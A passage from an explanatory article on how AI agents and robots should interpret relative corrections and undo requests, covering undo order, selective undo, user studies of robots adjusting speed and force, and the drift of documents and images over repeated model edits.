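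When changes include both additions and multiplications, the agent has to undo the latest one first. Suppose the lamp goes from 40 to 50 by adding 10, and then to 75 by increasing by half. Undoing the latest change first gives 50 and then 40, the original setting. Undoing the earliest change first gives 65 and then 43.3, which is wrong. If the changes are all additions or all multiplications, the agent can undo them in any order.

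The same is true of movements. If a robot arm slides out from under a shelf and then rises 20 cm, it has to come down before it slides back in, or it may hit the shelf.

### What "back off a bit" implies

"Back off a bit" usually implies that the last change went in the right direction but too far. The person found 60 too dim, since they asked for more light there, and now finds 70 too bright. Unless they have changed their mind, the target lies between the two. A simple rule is

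x′ = x − s · (x − x_prev),

where x is the current value, x_prev is the value before the last change, and s is the share to give back. With s = 0.5, the lamp goes from 70 to 65, which satisfies someone whose target is 67 with a tolerance of 2.

"A bit" suggests that the target is closer to the current value than to the previous one, so s should be at most a half, and probably less after a large jump. If the lamp went from 40 to 70 in one step, reversing half of that step would take it to 55, and few people would call 15 points "a bit". Reversing a quarter would take it to 62.5.

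Halving the remaining distance to 60 each time would never get the lamp below 60. If the person asks for less at 65 and again at 62.5, they may have misjudged 60 or changed their mind. The agent should then go back to ordinary steps, which can take it below 60.

The rule also fails if the last change was a mistake. An agent that misheard the direction, or changed the wrong quantity, should cancel the whole change. Sometimes there is no intermediate setting. If a three-speed fan has gone from 2 to 3, the only sensible retreat is to 2. Someone who says "back off" to a robot arm near their face is probably telling it to move away from them, whatever quantity it was adjusting.

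An agent should retreat further when the person is in pain or danger. Suppose the massage robot from earlier has raised its force from 10 to 12 and then 14 newtons when the person says "Ow, back off a bit". Returning to 12 may not be enough, because soreness can build up slowly and the person may be reacting to the earlier increase. The robot should release the pressure, or at least return to a force the person has already found comfortable for some time, and wait. If it retreats too far, the person loses a few seconds and can ask for more.

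Stopping first is right for an arm moving towards someone, but an arm already pressing on them has to release the pressure, because it would keep pressing if it froze. The robot should also check that its way back is clear, because retracing its path could trap a hand that has moved behind it.

### Removing one change and keeping the rest

A person may want to undo an earlier change but keep later ones, as in "keep the new ending, but undo what you did to the introduction". Software designers call this *selective undo* and distinguish it from *linear undo*, which goes back through the changes in reverse order. Berlage points out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that linear undo cannot remove an isolated command without also undoing everything after it.

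Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, developed selective undo for text editors that several people use at once. Suppose a document contains "abcd". One person inserts an "x" at position 4, giving "abcxd", and another inserts a "y" at position 1, giving "yabcxd". If the first person then wants to undo their insertion, deleting the letter at position 4 would remove the "c", because the "y" has moved every letter along by one place. The editor has to adjust the position to 5, so that it deletes the "x" and leaves "yabcd".

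Some changes depend on one another too closely for this. In another of their examples, someone doubles a circle's radius from 6 to 12, and then someone sets it to 4. If the program undoes the doubling by halving the current radius, the result is 2, a size the circle never had. Their framework detects when a later change depends on the one the user wants to remove, and keeps the earlier change until the later one is gone. An agent in this position should tell the user which other change would also have to be removed.

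Relative corrections to a single quantity nearly always depend on one another, because each responds to the result of the one before. For example, the lamp went from 40 to 50 and then, when the person asked for half as much again, to 75. If the agent undid only the first change, the second would take the lamp from 40 to 60. But the person asked for the second change while looking at 50, and might not have asked for the same increase at 40. Selective undo is much safer across separate quantities. If someone made a lamp brighter, then warmer in colour, then brighter again, "undo the colour" is clear, and the agent can restore the old colour without changing the brightness.

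To support this, the record must label each change with the quantity changed and the person who asked for it. Prakash and Knister note that people working in parallel on a shared document usually expect "undo" to reverse their own last change. This is less certain in a shared room, where everyone sees the same light and a person who says "undo" may be objecting to someone else's change.

The agent should also add each undo to the record as a new entry instead of erasing the change it cancels. The text editor Emacs does this, and its users can return to any earlier state, including the one before the undo. In some linear systems, if users make a new change after an undo, they can lose the ability to return to the state before the undo by undo and redo alone.

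### When the robot has already acted

Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system that lets robots handle corrected instructions at any point in a task. It looks for words such as "actually", "no", "sorry" and "I mean" at the beginning or end of a sentence. It then checks that the sentence resembles the previous instruction, so that "Wait for me to give you the block" doesn't count as a correction. What happens next depends on how far the robot has got:

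1. If someone is still teaching the robot a task, it stores only the corrected step. After "approach the Beta desk" and "actually, approach the Alpha desk", it doesn't learn to set off for the wrong desk first.
2. If the robot is moving but hasn't changed anything around it, it stops, replaces the relevant part of the instruction and carries on. "Actually, use the Beta desk" replaces the location but not the object to fetch.
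3. If the robot has already changed something, it stops and compares the current situation with the new goal. It undoes only what conflicts with that goal, then plans the rest.

Trials with a robot arm that assembled meals demonstrated the last case. In one trial, the arm was already placing peanut butter on the plate when the operator asked for fries instead of grapes. Both versions of the meal included peanut butter, so it stayed. In another, the arm had put a soda on the plate when the operator switched to a meal without one, so the arm removed the soda before starting the new meal.

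Thierauf and colleagues compared the system's interpretations with those of 30 people in an online survey. Participants saw pictures with short instructions and clicked on the object or place they thought the speaker meant. The system answered the same questions, and 997 of the 1,080 human answers (92 percent) matched its answers. Agreement was 95 percent for choosing blocks, 99 percent for choosing tools and 97 percent for moves to a named place, but only 79 percent for relative moves, such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead".

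Relative moves most resemble the commands given to a lamp or robot arm, and they leave it unclear whether the first move still counts. If a lamp is at 40, "up 10" followed by "no, down 10 instead" could leave it at 30, if the agent cancels the first change, or at 40, if it goes down from 50. The system cancels the first change, and most participants seem to have agreed with this. The disagreements were too few and too varied to explain. An agent can reasonably treat "instead" and "actually" as cancelling the previous step, and a plain "down 10" as starting from the current value. But the participants clicked on still pictures, so the study tests how people interpret corrections, not how they would react to a robot that had already moved.

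The method also assumes that the robot can reverse what it did. Thierauf and colleagues point out that it can't unbreak an object or take back something it has said. In such cases it can only use *compensation*, a further action that repairs the effect without restoring the original state. Suppose a cooking robot has put 10 grams of salt into 2 litres of soup, and the person says "back off a bit". The robot can't take the salt out, but it can add half a litre of water. This lowers the concentration from 5 to 4 grams per litre, but it also makes more soup and weakens all the other flavours. When an agent can't undo a step in one direction, it should take smaller steps in that direction from the start and tell the person what it has restored and what it hasn't.

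A common approach to tasks with many steps is to give each step a compensating action. If the task fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order. An agent that has booked a room and then emailed the guests would first email a correction and then cancel the room. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on risky actions by language agents, traces this approach to work on databases by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. *POLAR* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), *POLAR* works out possible ways to reverse an action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low.

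*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, including systems that can only restore their own stored facts. Reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, was rarer still. A developer should therefore test undo by checking the device or document itself, because an agent may restore its notes without reversing the change it made there.

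### Saved versions of text and images

With generated text or images, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly from a saved copy. Asking the model to reverse its own edit is riskier, because the edited version may no longer contain the information needed to reverse it. Many different reports could have the same summary, just as 42 and 43 both became 34 on the lamp. If the agent shortens a report and the user then says "make it long again", a model without access to the original has to invent the missing details.

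*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well language models reverse edits to documents from 52 professional fields. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one in date order. Each step ran in a new session without the earlier conversation. The score measures how closely the final document's content matches the original, with 100 for a perfect match. The table shows results after one such round trip for some of the 19 models.

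| Model | Average score | Runs that lost 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 6.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 13.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 77.2% |

The better models usually lost little or nothing, but they occasionally did serious damage that the averages don't show. This is the main danger for users, who would have little reason to check for damage after asking for an undo. Losses grew over repeated round trips, which the section on drift covers.

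These scores don't measure how often a model fails when someone says "undo" in a chat. Laban told VentureBeat, in *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, that the models didn't know which step was the backward one. In an ordinary chat, the model may still be able to copy the original from the conversation. The scores also don't separate errors in the first edit from errors in its reversal, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. The scoring ignored changes in wording or layout that kept the meaning, so even a score of 100 doesn't guarantee that users would get their own sentences back. Newer models may do better, and a saved copy avoids such losses altogether. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can reduce them by checking the results.

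Reordering the sections of a document destroys the original order, so for edits like this in their test, Laban and colleagues had the model write the old order to a separate file that it could use to reverse the edit.

Reversing an edit is harder with images. In a smaller test by Laban and colleagues, the best of nine image models scored only 63.2 after one round trip. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that alternates edits with requests to reverse them. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 120 images with the editor FLUX.2. An automatic check found that both the edit and its reversal had succeeded in 89 percent of pairs. Yet after ten rounds the images differed from the originals by 0.48 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference on which identical images score 0. When the editor only had to keep the image unchanged for ten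 rounds, the difference was still 0.41. So most of the damage probably came from running the editor at all, and checking only whether the edit was reversed won't detect it.

Their other test, PasteBench, is closer to someone trying out additions and then changing their mind. It adds ten objects to a photograph one at a time, then removes them in reverse order. Over 20 scenes, the standard editor ended with a difference of 0.61, and Libman and colleagues' proposed method reduced this to 0.13. In one scene, a competing method also erased a parked car that had been in the original photograph, which shows that reversing the order isn't enough when each removal can damage something else.

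An agent that edits text or images should therefore handle going back like this:

1. Before each edit, save an exact copy with a number and the user's command.
2. When the user asks to go back, let the model identify the version, but have ordinary code restore it.
3. If two versions fit the description, show both and ask.
4. Keep the later versions, in case the user wants to return to them.

Step 2 still requires the model because people rarely refer to versions by number. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of long conversations, includes requests for "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The model may pick the wrong plan, but if it returns only a version number, it can't also introduce errors by retyping the text.

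Saved versions alone aren't enough for selective undo. If a user wants to drop the second of three edits, no saved version contains only the first and third. The agent can restore the version from before the second edit and reapply the third, but the model may carry it out differently. For text, the agent can reduce this risk by copying in the passages that the third edit added.

With images and video, the agent can keep the original and a list of the edits that still apply, so that "undo the hat" removes one item from the list. *VideoBanana* (2026) tested a related approach on video-editing conversations of five to eight turns, in which users revised, undid and redid earlier edits. It tracked the state users had requested across all turns so far, instead of treating each request separately. With the same underlying editor, accuracy on the final turn rose from 50.6 to 85.3.

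## What studies of people correcting robots show

The update rules so far rely on people to ask for a change when they want one and to say nothing when they're satisfied. Studies with real robots suggest that people do this only roughly. People can also be sure that a robot followed their command when it did nothing, so asking users whether an update rule works is a seriously unreliable way to test it.

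### What people correct and what they let pass

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times each. Participants could push the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. The arm headed for the right hole in 75 percent of its moves for half the participants and in 25 percent for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning, but it followed fixed paths.

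People left 3 percent of the good robot's mistakes uncorrected, compared with 11 percent of the poor robot's. They also interfered with 10 percent of the good robot's correct moves, compared with 2 percent of the poor robot's. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The evidence that tiredness caused the missed corrections is mixed. The poor robot needed three times as many corrections, but people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

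These rates affect how an agent should interpret silence. The poor robot made 48 mistakes in 64 moves. People left about 5 of those mistakes uncorrected, along with nearly all of the 16 correct moves, so about a quarter of the moves they left alone were wrong. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1 percent. (The paper reports these shares as 4 and 7 percent, which don't fit its other numbers.) An agent that has recently made many mistakes should therefore be slow to treat silence as approval.

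The study also found that corrections made with more effort were more precise, as is commonly assumed, but the correlation was weak. A robot should therefore trust a forceful push only slightly more than a gentle one.

The timing of a correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* used 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected motion with the one it replaced was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour before the correction was better for predicting when someone would step in.

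People who can adjust a robot themselves don't search the way a staircase procedure does. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people tuned a hip exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the legs swing, as they walked on a treadmill. They used a thumbstick to change four timings that shaped the motors' push. The interface let them change several timings at once, but they changed only one in 97.5 percent of cases. Some moved a timing in only one direction from its starting value.

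Schäfer and colleagues expected the steps to shrink as people neared a setting they liked, but this didn't happen. They suggest that the timings affect one another, so people had to keep readjusting them. Rules that halve the step at each reversal may therefore leave it too small. For example, if someone fine-tunes the speed of a massage robot, then changes its force and returns to the speed, they may need larger steps than the ones they finished with. The agent should let the step for a quantity grow again once a related quantity has changed.

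### Corrections that change what a joystick does

Cui and colleagues' robot arm, LILAC, mostly avoids having to choose a step at all. The arm can move and turn in six ways, but its user has a joystick with only two axes. A learned model turns the latest sentence and the current situation into a table B of six rows and two columns, and the arm's movement is

a = B · z,

where z holds the joystick's two values. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick one way moves the gripper towards the book. If the book reaches the shelf at an angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then controls the tilt. The words choose the direction and the user's hand sets the amount, so the system barely needs to interpret "a little bit".

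The model learned from 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of recorded corrections. It needed so little data partly because a language model, GPT-3, first classifies each sentence by whether it depends on the objects in the scene. "Towards the blue marker" does, but "tilt down" doesn't, so the robot can learn "tilt down" from very few examples and use it anywhere.

Twelve university students each tried three systems on three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer by a small knob, with two attempts per task on each system. The systems were LILAC, an earlier version called LILA that had the joystick but no corrections, and a robot that learned from the same demonstrations and carried out the instruction by itself. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, with statistically significant advantages in grasping the object, carrying it and finishing the task.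 It also scored significantly better on six of the seven survey questions.

Some participants soon abandoned the controls that came with the main instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving one axis at a time. The study didn't include an ordinary joystick with a button for switching axes, so it can't show how much language added beyond that kind of control. Participants also disagreed about whether "rotate" and "tilt" referred to their own viewpoint or the robot's. Because the model used only the latest sentence, it couldn't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that".

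Later systems dropped the joystick and relied more on the language model. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) tested a speech interface for a feeding robot with 11 older adults. BRIDGE, an assistive robot system by Wang and colleagues, added the ability to change a movement partway through, a memory of the previous exchange and spoken replies.

### Spoken changes to position, speed and force

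BRIDGE starts with a planned movement, such as wiping someone's arm from wrist to elbow. When the person speaks, the robot pauses and a language model (GPT-4.1 in the study) turns the words into multipliers. A plain command doubles or halves the value. For words such as "slightly" or "much", the model chooses a multiplier from one third to three.

The changes accumulate. If a spoon is moving at 0.03 metres per second, the first "faster" raises its speed to 0.06. A second would raise it to 0.12, but the safety cap holds it at 0.10. The limit of 3 applies to each command separately, so without the cap a few commands could produce a very high speed.

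A correction can also apply to one part of the body. If the person says "press harder at my elbow", the force at a distance d from the elbow is multiplied by

1 + (k − 1) · e^(−d² / 2σ²),

where k is the multiplier and σ is 7 cm. With a force of 5 newtons and k = 2, the robot presses with 10 newtons at the elbow, 8.0 at 7 cm away and 5.7 at 14 cm. This avoids a sudden jump in force at the edge of the area, though someone who is sore only at one spot might want a narrower spread.

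When a correction is about position, the robot shifts its path closer to a body part or further from it. "Move up" on an arm means towards the next joint, for example from the wrist to the elbow.

BRIDGE stores the last exchange, so it can interpret "a little bit more" and "undo that", which LILAC couldn't. But it undoes a doubling by halving instead of restoring a saved value, which causes the problems described in the previous section. If doubling a speed of 0.06 exceeds the cap of 0.10 and the robot stores the capped speed, "undo that" gives 0.05 instead of 0.06. The problem is worse for position, because BRIDGE uses one formula to move closer to a body part and another to move away, and the two don't generally cancel.

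Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 adults aged 74 to 90, only two of whom had any experience with autonomous robots. Each person did three tasks:

- **Scratching.** The robot started near the wrist, and the person had to direct it to a marked area on the upper forearm.
- **Feeding.** The robot offered three spoonfuls of applesauce, deliberately slowly at first, and the person adjusted the speed to a comfortable level.
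- **Bathing.** The robot wiped the forearm four times with a dry cloth, and the person adjusted the force to their liking.

Participants did each task once with the full system, once with a version that made the same changes but never spoke, and once with a version that paused when they spoke and then carried on exactly as before. The order varied between participants.

With both adjustable versions, people brought the tool to the marked area in the scratching task and raised the speed to three or four times its starting value in the feeding task. Ratings of success and control didn't differ significantly between these two versions and were far higher than for the version that changed nothing. The robot responded an average of 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking.

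People tended to watch first, then made frequent changes when the task was about 15 to 30 percent complete, and fewer, smaller ones after that. In the scratching and bathing tasks, more than 80 percent of the changes came before the task was 65 percent complete. An agent should therefore be ready for several commands in quick succession early on.

The spoken replies raised ratings of whether the robot felt interactive, whether it had understood, and whether people could tell what had changed. Afterwards, all 18 participants said they preferred the version that spoke.

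BRIDGE spoke to confirm each change in a short sentence and to ask a question when it couldn't tell what the person wanted, which happened after 17 percent of utterances. Participants welcomed the questions, but while some valued the confirmations, others found them unnecessary. The silent version had neither, so the ratings can't show which made the difference. The interviews suggest that the questions mattered more, because without them people couldn't tell whether the robot had failed to understand.

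### Believing that a command worked

In the scratching task, people saw at once that the unresponsive version wasn't following their corrections, and three quarters rated their success at 2 or lower out of 7. In the bathing task, the same version kept pressing with the same force whatever people said, yet three quarters rated their success at 5 or higher. These ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the full system.

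The rating question asked whether people had achieved the task's objective, so someone who found the original force comfortable could honestly give a high score. That doesn't explain everything, because some participants said they had felt the force change, and a few reported changes in speed during feeding that hadn't happened. Wang and colleagues connect this to research on the *illusion of control*, in which people credit their own actions with whatever happens next. The robot also paused whenever someone spoke and then started again, which may have contributed because it could easily seem like a response.

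Similar effects occur without robots. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a study in which buttons that supposedly regulated social media content made people feel more in control and trust the system more, although the control was illusory. In other studies, researchers told players that a game was adapting to their performance when it wasn't.

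The bathing result means that developers can't use satisfaction ratings to validate an update rule. The unresponsive robot was in effect using a multiplier of 1 for every command. If people can't reliably tell a multiplier of 1 from a multiplier of 2, their ratings won't show whether 1.5 would be better than either. The silent version's success ratings were also about as high as BRIDGE's, even though it did nothing after an utterance that BRIDGE would have questioned.

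Ratings can also be low when a robot is helping. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, people's sense of controlling their movements fell from 0.80 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the exoskeleton began to assist them with the settings they had chosen. Yet they used 16.6 percent less energy to walk than when it gave no help.

A test of an update rule needs at least these measures besides ratings:

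1. **The change itself.** Measure the quantity before and after each command with a sensor, and count the commands after which it moved in the wrong direction or not at all. The number that the software sent to the motor isn't enough.
2. **Distance from a known target.** Give participants a target, as in the scratching task, and record the final error, the number of commands and the number of reversals. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* did something similar with five novices, who had to teach the robot assigned preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics.
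3. **A version that does nothing.** Include trials in which the agent acknowledges commands without acting on them. If ratings stay high, they aren't measuring the rule.
4. **A blind comparison.** When only the person can judge the right value, have them compare the final setting with a slightly different one without knowing which is which.

### Can people recognise their own settings?

Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, ran a blind comparison of this kind. Thirty people tuned how a robot arm handed them an object: its speed, the three coordinates of the handover point, and how hard they had to pull before it let go. The method resembles an eye test, in which an optician shows two lenses and asks which is clearer. For each quantity, it works like this:

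1. Show the lowest and highest values, and keep the one the person prefers.
2. Compare the preferred value with the midpoint.
3. If the new option wins, go one step further in the same direction. If the old one wins, try from the other direction.
4. Stop when the two options are less than a step apart, or when the same option has won four times in a row.

This took each person about 19 choices and 10 to 12 minutes. People rated the workload as low, at 2.7 out of 7, although they had performed nearly 40 handovers. Two found the process too repetitive or not enjoyable. A few were surprised by handovers that were too fast or came too close, which can happen with any method that begins by showing both ends of the scale.

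Participants then saw five pairs of handovers. In each pair, one handover used their own setting and the other changed one quantity by a step or two. They picked their own in 3.19 pairs on average, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. They were right 75 percent of the time when the speed differed, 58 percent for pulling force, and 53 percent for position. The blind test therefore supports the tuned speeds, but gives little evidence that the exact positions mattered to people.

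The handovers also became more fluent by objective measures, with less waiting between one partner's action and the other's. These gains didn't correlate with people's own sense of how fluent the handovers were. No comparison group did 40 handovers without tuning, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Exoskeleton researchers have used similar checks. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight people make 12 choices between pairs of assistance patterns, walking with each for 20 seconds. Most then preferred their final pattern to an altered one, but four of the eight did not when the researchers altered how quickly the assistance built up. Ramella and colleagues think people notice this rate less once the strength and timing of the peak are right. If so, a developer could keep the rate constant and not ask people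 about it.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019), three people walked in an exoskeleton that moved their legs, with steps between 8 and 18 cm long. After each trial, they said whether they preferred it to the previous one and could ask for a longer or shorter step. "Longer" meant 2 cm, or 20 percent of the range, and "slightly longer" meant 1 cm. After 20 trials, each person walked with the step lengths that the algorithm rated best, average and worst, in random order. All three ranked them in the same order as the algorithm, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. This shows that the algorithm could distinguish good step lengths from bad ones, but not that it had found the best.

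The algorithm stored each request as a preference for the suggested length over the current one, which can be wrong when the current length is near the target. If someone at 13.5 cm wants 14 cm and says "longer", the algorithm records that they prefer 15.5 cm to 13.5 cm, although 15.5 cm is further from what they want. It can reduce the effect of such errors by giving these suggestions less weight than direct choices. As with the lamp, it would be safer to store only that the target is above 13.5 cm.

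A blind test also needs enough answers. If ten people judge five pairs each, guessing gives 25 right answers out of 50 on average, and 32 or more would happen by luck about 3 percent of the time. This assumes that answers from the same person are independent, so adding people is safer than adding pairs per person. The altered setting should differ by more than the smallest difference people can notice but by less than the update rule's typical error, or the test will be too hard or too easy.

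### Speech, pushes and choices compared

No single study here compares spoken steps, physical pushes and pairwise choices. The tuning studies at least show how much time each approach takes.

| Study | Feedback | Quantities tuned | Effort per person | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupte and colleagues | choice between two options | 5, one at a time | about 19 choices in 10–12 minutes | recognised own setting in 3.19 of 5 pairs |
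| Ramella and colleagues | choice between two options | 6 together | 12 choices in at least 9 minutes | failed for 4 of 8 people on one kind of change |
| Tucker and colleagues | comparison with the last trial, plus "longer" or "shorter" | 1 | 20 trials | 3 of 3 blind rankings matched |
| Schäfer and colleagues | own adjustments by thumbstick | 4 | about 30 settings in 11 minutes | 16.6% less energy used |

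Choices are slow to collect because the person usually has to experience two options before giving one answer. Twenty trials in separate pairs give 10 answers. If the person instead compares each trial with the one before, as in Tucker and colleagues' study, 20 trials give 19 answers and up to 20 suggestions. Comparing with earlier trials as well doesn't work well, because their users had trouble remembering more than two trials at once. In their simulations, adding suggestions always improved the result, though the simulated user never suggested a change in the wrong direction.

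A clear advantage of offering a choice is that the person doesn't need to know what to change. Someone may feel that one walking pattern is more comfortable without being able to say "start the push earlier". When they do know what to change, spoken corrections are probably quicker, as typed comments were in Yang and colleagues' study.

Pushing a robot's arm works well for correcting its position, because the person can show both the direction and the amount. But pushing takes strength and reach, which many users of assistive robots don't have, and one push can change several features by accident. Speech doesn't require strength or reach and can name a single quantity, but the agent has to decide how much to change it. A spoken correction can also fail without the person noticing, as in the bathing task, whereas someone who pushes an arm feels it move.

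It therefore makes sense for an agent to use spoken steps or pushes to get close, then offer one or two choices between nearby settings if the person keeps reversing or says that something still feels wrong. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) offers some support for mixing kinds of feedback. In its user study, a robot that learned from demonstrations, corrections and choices generally did better than the methods it was compared with, though the study wasn't about spoken steps.

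### Reporting a change and asking a question

BRIDGE's language model writes the confirmation in the same response as the new setting, before the robot moves. A confirmation such as "I'm decreasing the pressure by half" therefore describes a planned change, and it would be false if the speed or force controller then failed. One participant found such confirmations "reassuring" at first but thought they could become "annoying" in long-term use. Another said the robot didn't need to repeat what it was going to do.

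The following procedure is meant to keep what people valued without the constant talk. It is a design proposal, since the BRIDGE study had only one session per person and didn't test how replies should change over time.

1. **Show that the command arrived.** A short tone or light is enough. It should differ from the signal for a completed change, so that people don't mistake one for the other.
2. **If the command is unclear, ask before changing anything.** After "this doesn't feel good", BRIDGE asks a short, open question and doesn't suggest an answer. If the person named a place, the question should too, as in "What feels wrong at your elbow?" If they can't say, the agent can offer two settings to compare.
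3. **Make the change and measure it.** For a massage robot, this means reading the force sensor after the next stroke.
4. **Decide whether to report it.** A lamp that visibly brightens needs no comment. If the change is hard to see or feel, the agent should name the quantity and the direction, for example "I'm pressing about half as hard now."
5. **Always report a failure.** If the measured force hasn't changed, the agent should say so, even if the person seems satisfied. The same applies if it changed only part of the way because of a limit.
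6. **Shorten the confirmations as the person gets used to the agent.** After about five successful commands for the same quantity, a tone can replace the sentence. The number is a guess, and people should be able to choose full sentences, tones or silence.
7. **Bring the sentences back when they're useful again.** This includes the first change to a new quantity, an unusually large step, a new user, and a repeated command, which may mean that the person didn't notice the last change.

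## Drift when each edit builds on the last

When an agent edits a report or a photograph, it usually makes each new version from the previous one, so anything lost in one edit stays missing from later versions. The result can drift far from what the person intended even if each change looked fine on its own. A lamp doesn't have this problem, because at a setting of 65 it gives the same light whether it took one command or ten to get there.

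Drift has three main sources. Small errors compound when each output becomes the next input. Later turns can build on a command the agent misread. And the person's standard can shift as they get used to each new version.

### Small losses that compound

Suppose someone gives ten commands about the introduction of a report, and the agent rewrites the whole report each time. If each rewrite damages a share e of the content that nobody asked to change, the share that survives n edits is

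(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each edit damages 2 percent of the content that should have stayed the same, ten edits leave 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent of it intact and damage the other 18 percent.

| Loss per edit | Left after 10 edits | Left after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |

A check that accepts any edit with a loss of 2 percent or less would pass all ten.

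Real losses are less regular. In the round-trip test described earlier, the three best models that Laban and colleagues tested kept an average of 95 percent of a document after two edits, 82 percent after ten and 75 percent after twenty. If they had continued to lose content at the rate of the first two edits, they would have kept 78 percent after ten and 61 percent after twenty, so the losses slowed. Perhaps the most fragile content was lost first, or the test's reuse of some edits helped.

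A short test can also hide differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

### Misread commands that later turns build on

Suppose someone asks for a "tighter" report because it repeats itself, but the agent shortens every sentence and leaves the repetition in. If the person then says "a bit more", the agent shortens the sentences again. It has followed the second command correctly given how it understood the first, but the report is now further from what the person wanted.

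*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a similar problem in 15 models on six kinds of task. The models performed 39 percent worse on average when simulated users revealed their request bit by bit than when they gave it all at once. They made assumptions early, tried to finish too soon and then relied too heavily on their first attempts. However, the simulated users were adding missing details rather than giving relative corrections, and the models are now old.

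A model's own replies seem to contribute to the problem. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), removing the model's earlier replies from conversations about maths problems recovered some of the lost accuracy. In one example, a detail that the model had invented carried over through several turns and led to a wrong answer. An agent can't discard its last reply entirely, because a command like "a bit more" refers to it, but it can keep only the command, the change and the resulting value in its record.

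An error is harder to spot once the surrounding text agrees with it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a passage that puts a water content at "roughly" 1.5 percent. An AI editor replaces "roughly" with "exactly", so a real value of 1.49 percent, which fit the old wording, now contradicts the text. The problem is visible to anyone who compares the old and new sentences, but much less obvious if the editor then rewrites the rest of the passage to match.

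When the person does notice a misreading, the agent should find the turn where it began. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews research finding that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is. If the person says "no, I meant less repetition", the agent should go back to the version before "tighter" and redo the later changes from there, because patching the latest version would leave the shortened sentences in place.

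### A standard that shifts

People judge a result partly by what they have just seen, as the virtual dog's trainers did in the study of praise and blame. Suppose someone likes photographs to be 10 points more vivid than whatever looks normal to them. At first 50 looks normal, so they ask for more until the photograph reaches 60. After they have looked at it for a while, their idea of normal moves halfway to the new level, from 50 to 55, so they want 65. The same shift then moves normal to 60, and they want 70. Each round adds 5 points, even though the agent carries out every command correctly.

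This is only an illustration, and the direct evidence is thin. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites work showing that models can do worse when users revise their intent over several turns, but deliberately revising intent is different from slowly getting used to something.

The agent can't tell from the commands alone whether a shift is a mistake. Someone who sees the original photograph again might find the version at 70 garish. They might also still prefer the version at 70, in which case the agent has nothing to fix.

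### Repeated revision of text

A command like "shorter" doesn't specify an amount. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models revise when the feedback is exact. An automatic checker listed what was still wrong with a draft, such as how many words had to be cut and which required phrases were missing. Each of 19 models could revise a draft up to eight times. There were 480 cases for each of three kinds of requirement: an exact length, particular words in particular places, and combinations such as a set number of sentences that avoid certain words.

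Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On exact length, the closest to "shorter", GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, but Qwen3.7 Plus only 43 percent. Size predicted success poorly, since the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 79 percent and the larger Qwen3 32B only 30. Better first drafts don't explain the gap either. When Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama fixed 76 to 85 percent of them and the others 8 to 34 percent.

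Some models barely respond to requests for small changes. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when the checker's feedback called for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. A model like this may leave the length unchanged however often the person repeats "a bit shorter".

Failed runs usually got stuck. On the exact-length task, 85 percent of them returned to an earlier draft, character for character, and 55 percent ended with three identical drafts. Others looped, as the lamp did with fixed steps. Jiang and colleagues then deleted the earlier conversation from 203 stuck runs by two small models. This raised the models' chances of escaping the repetition on the next revision by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. On other tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made escape less likely.

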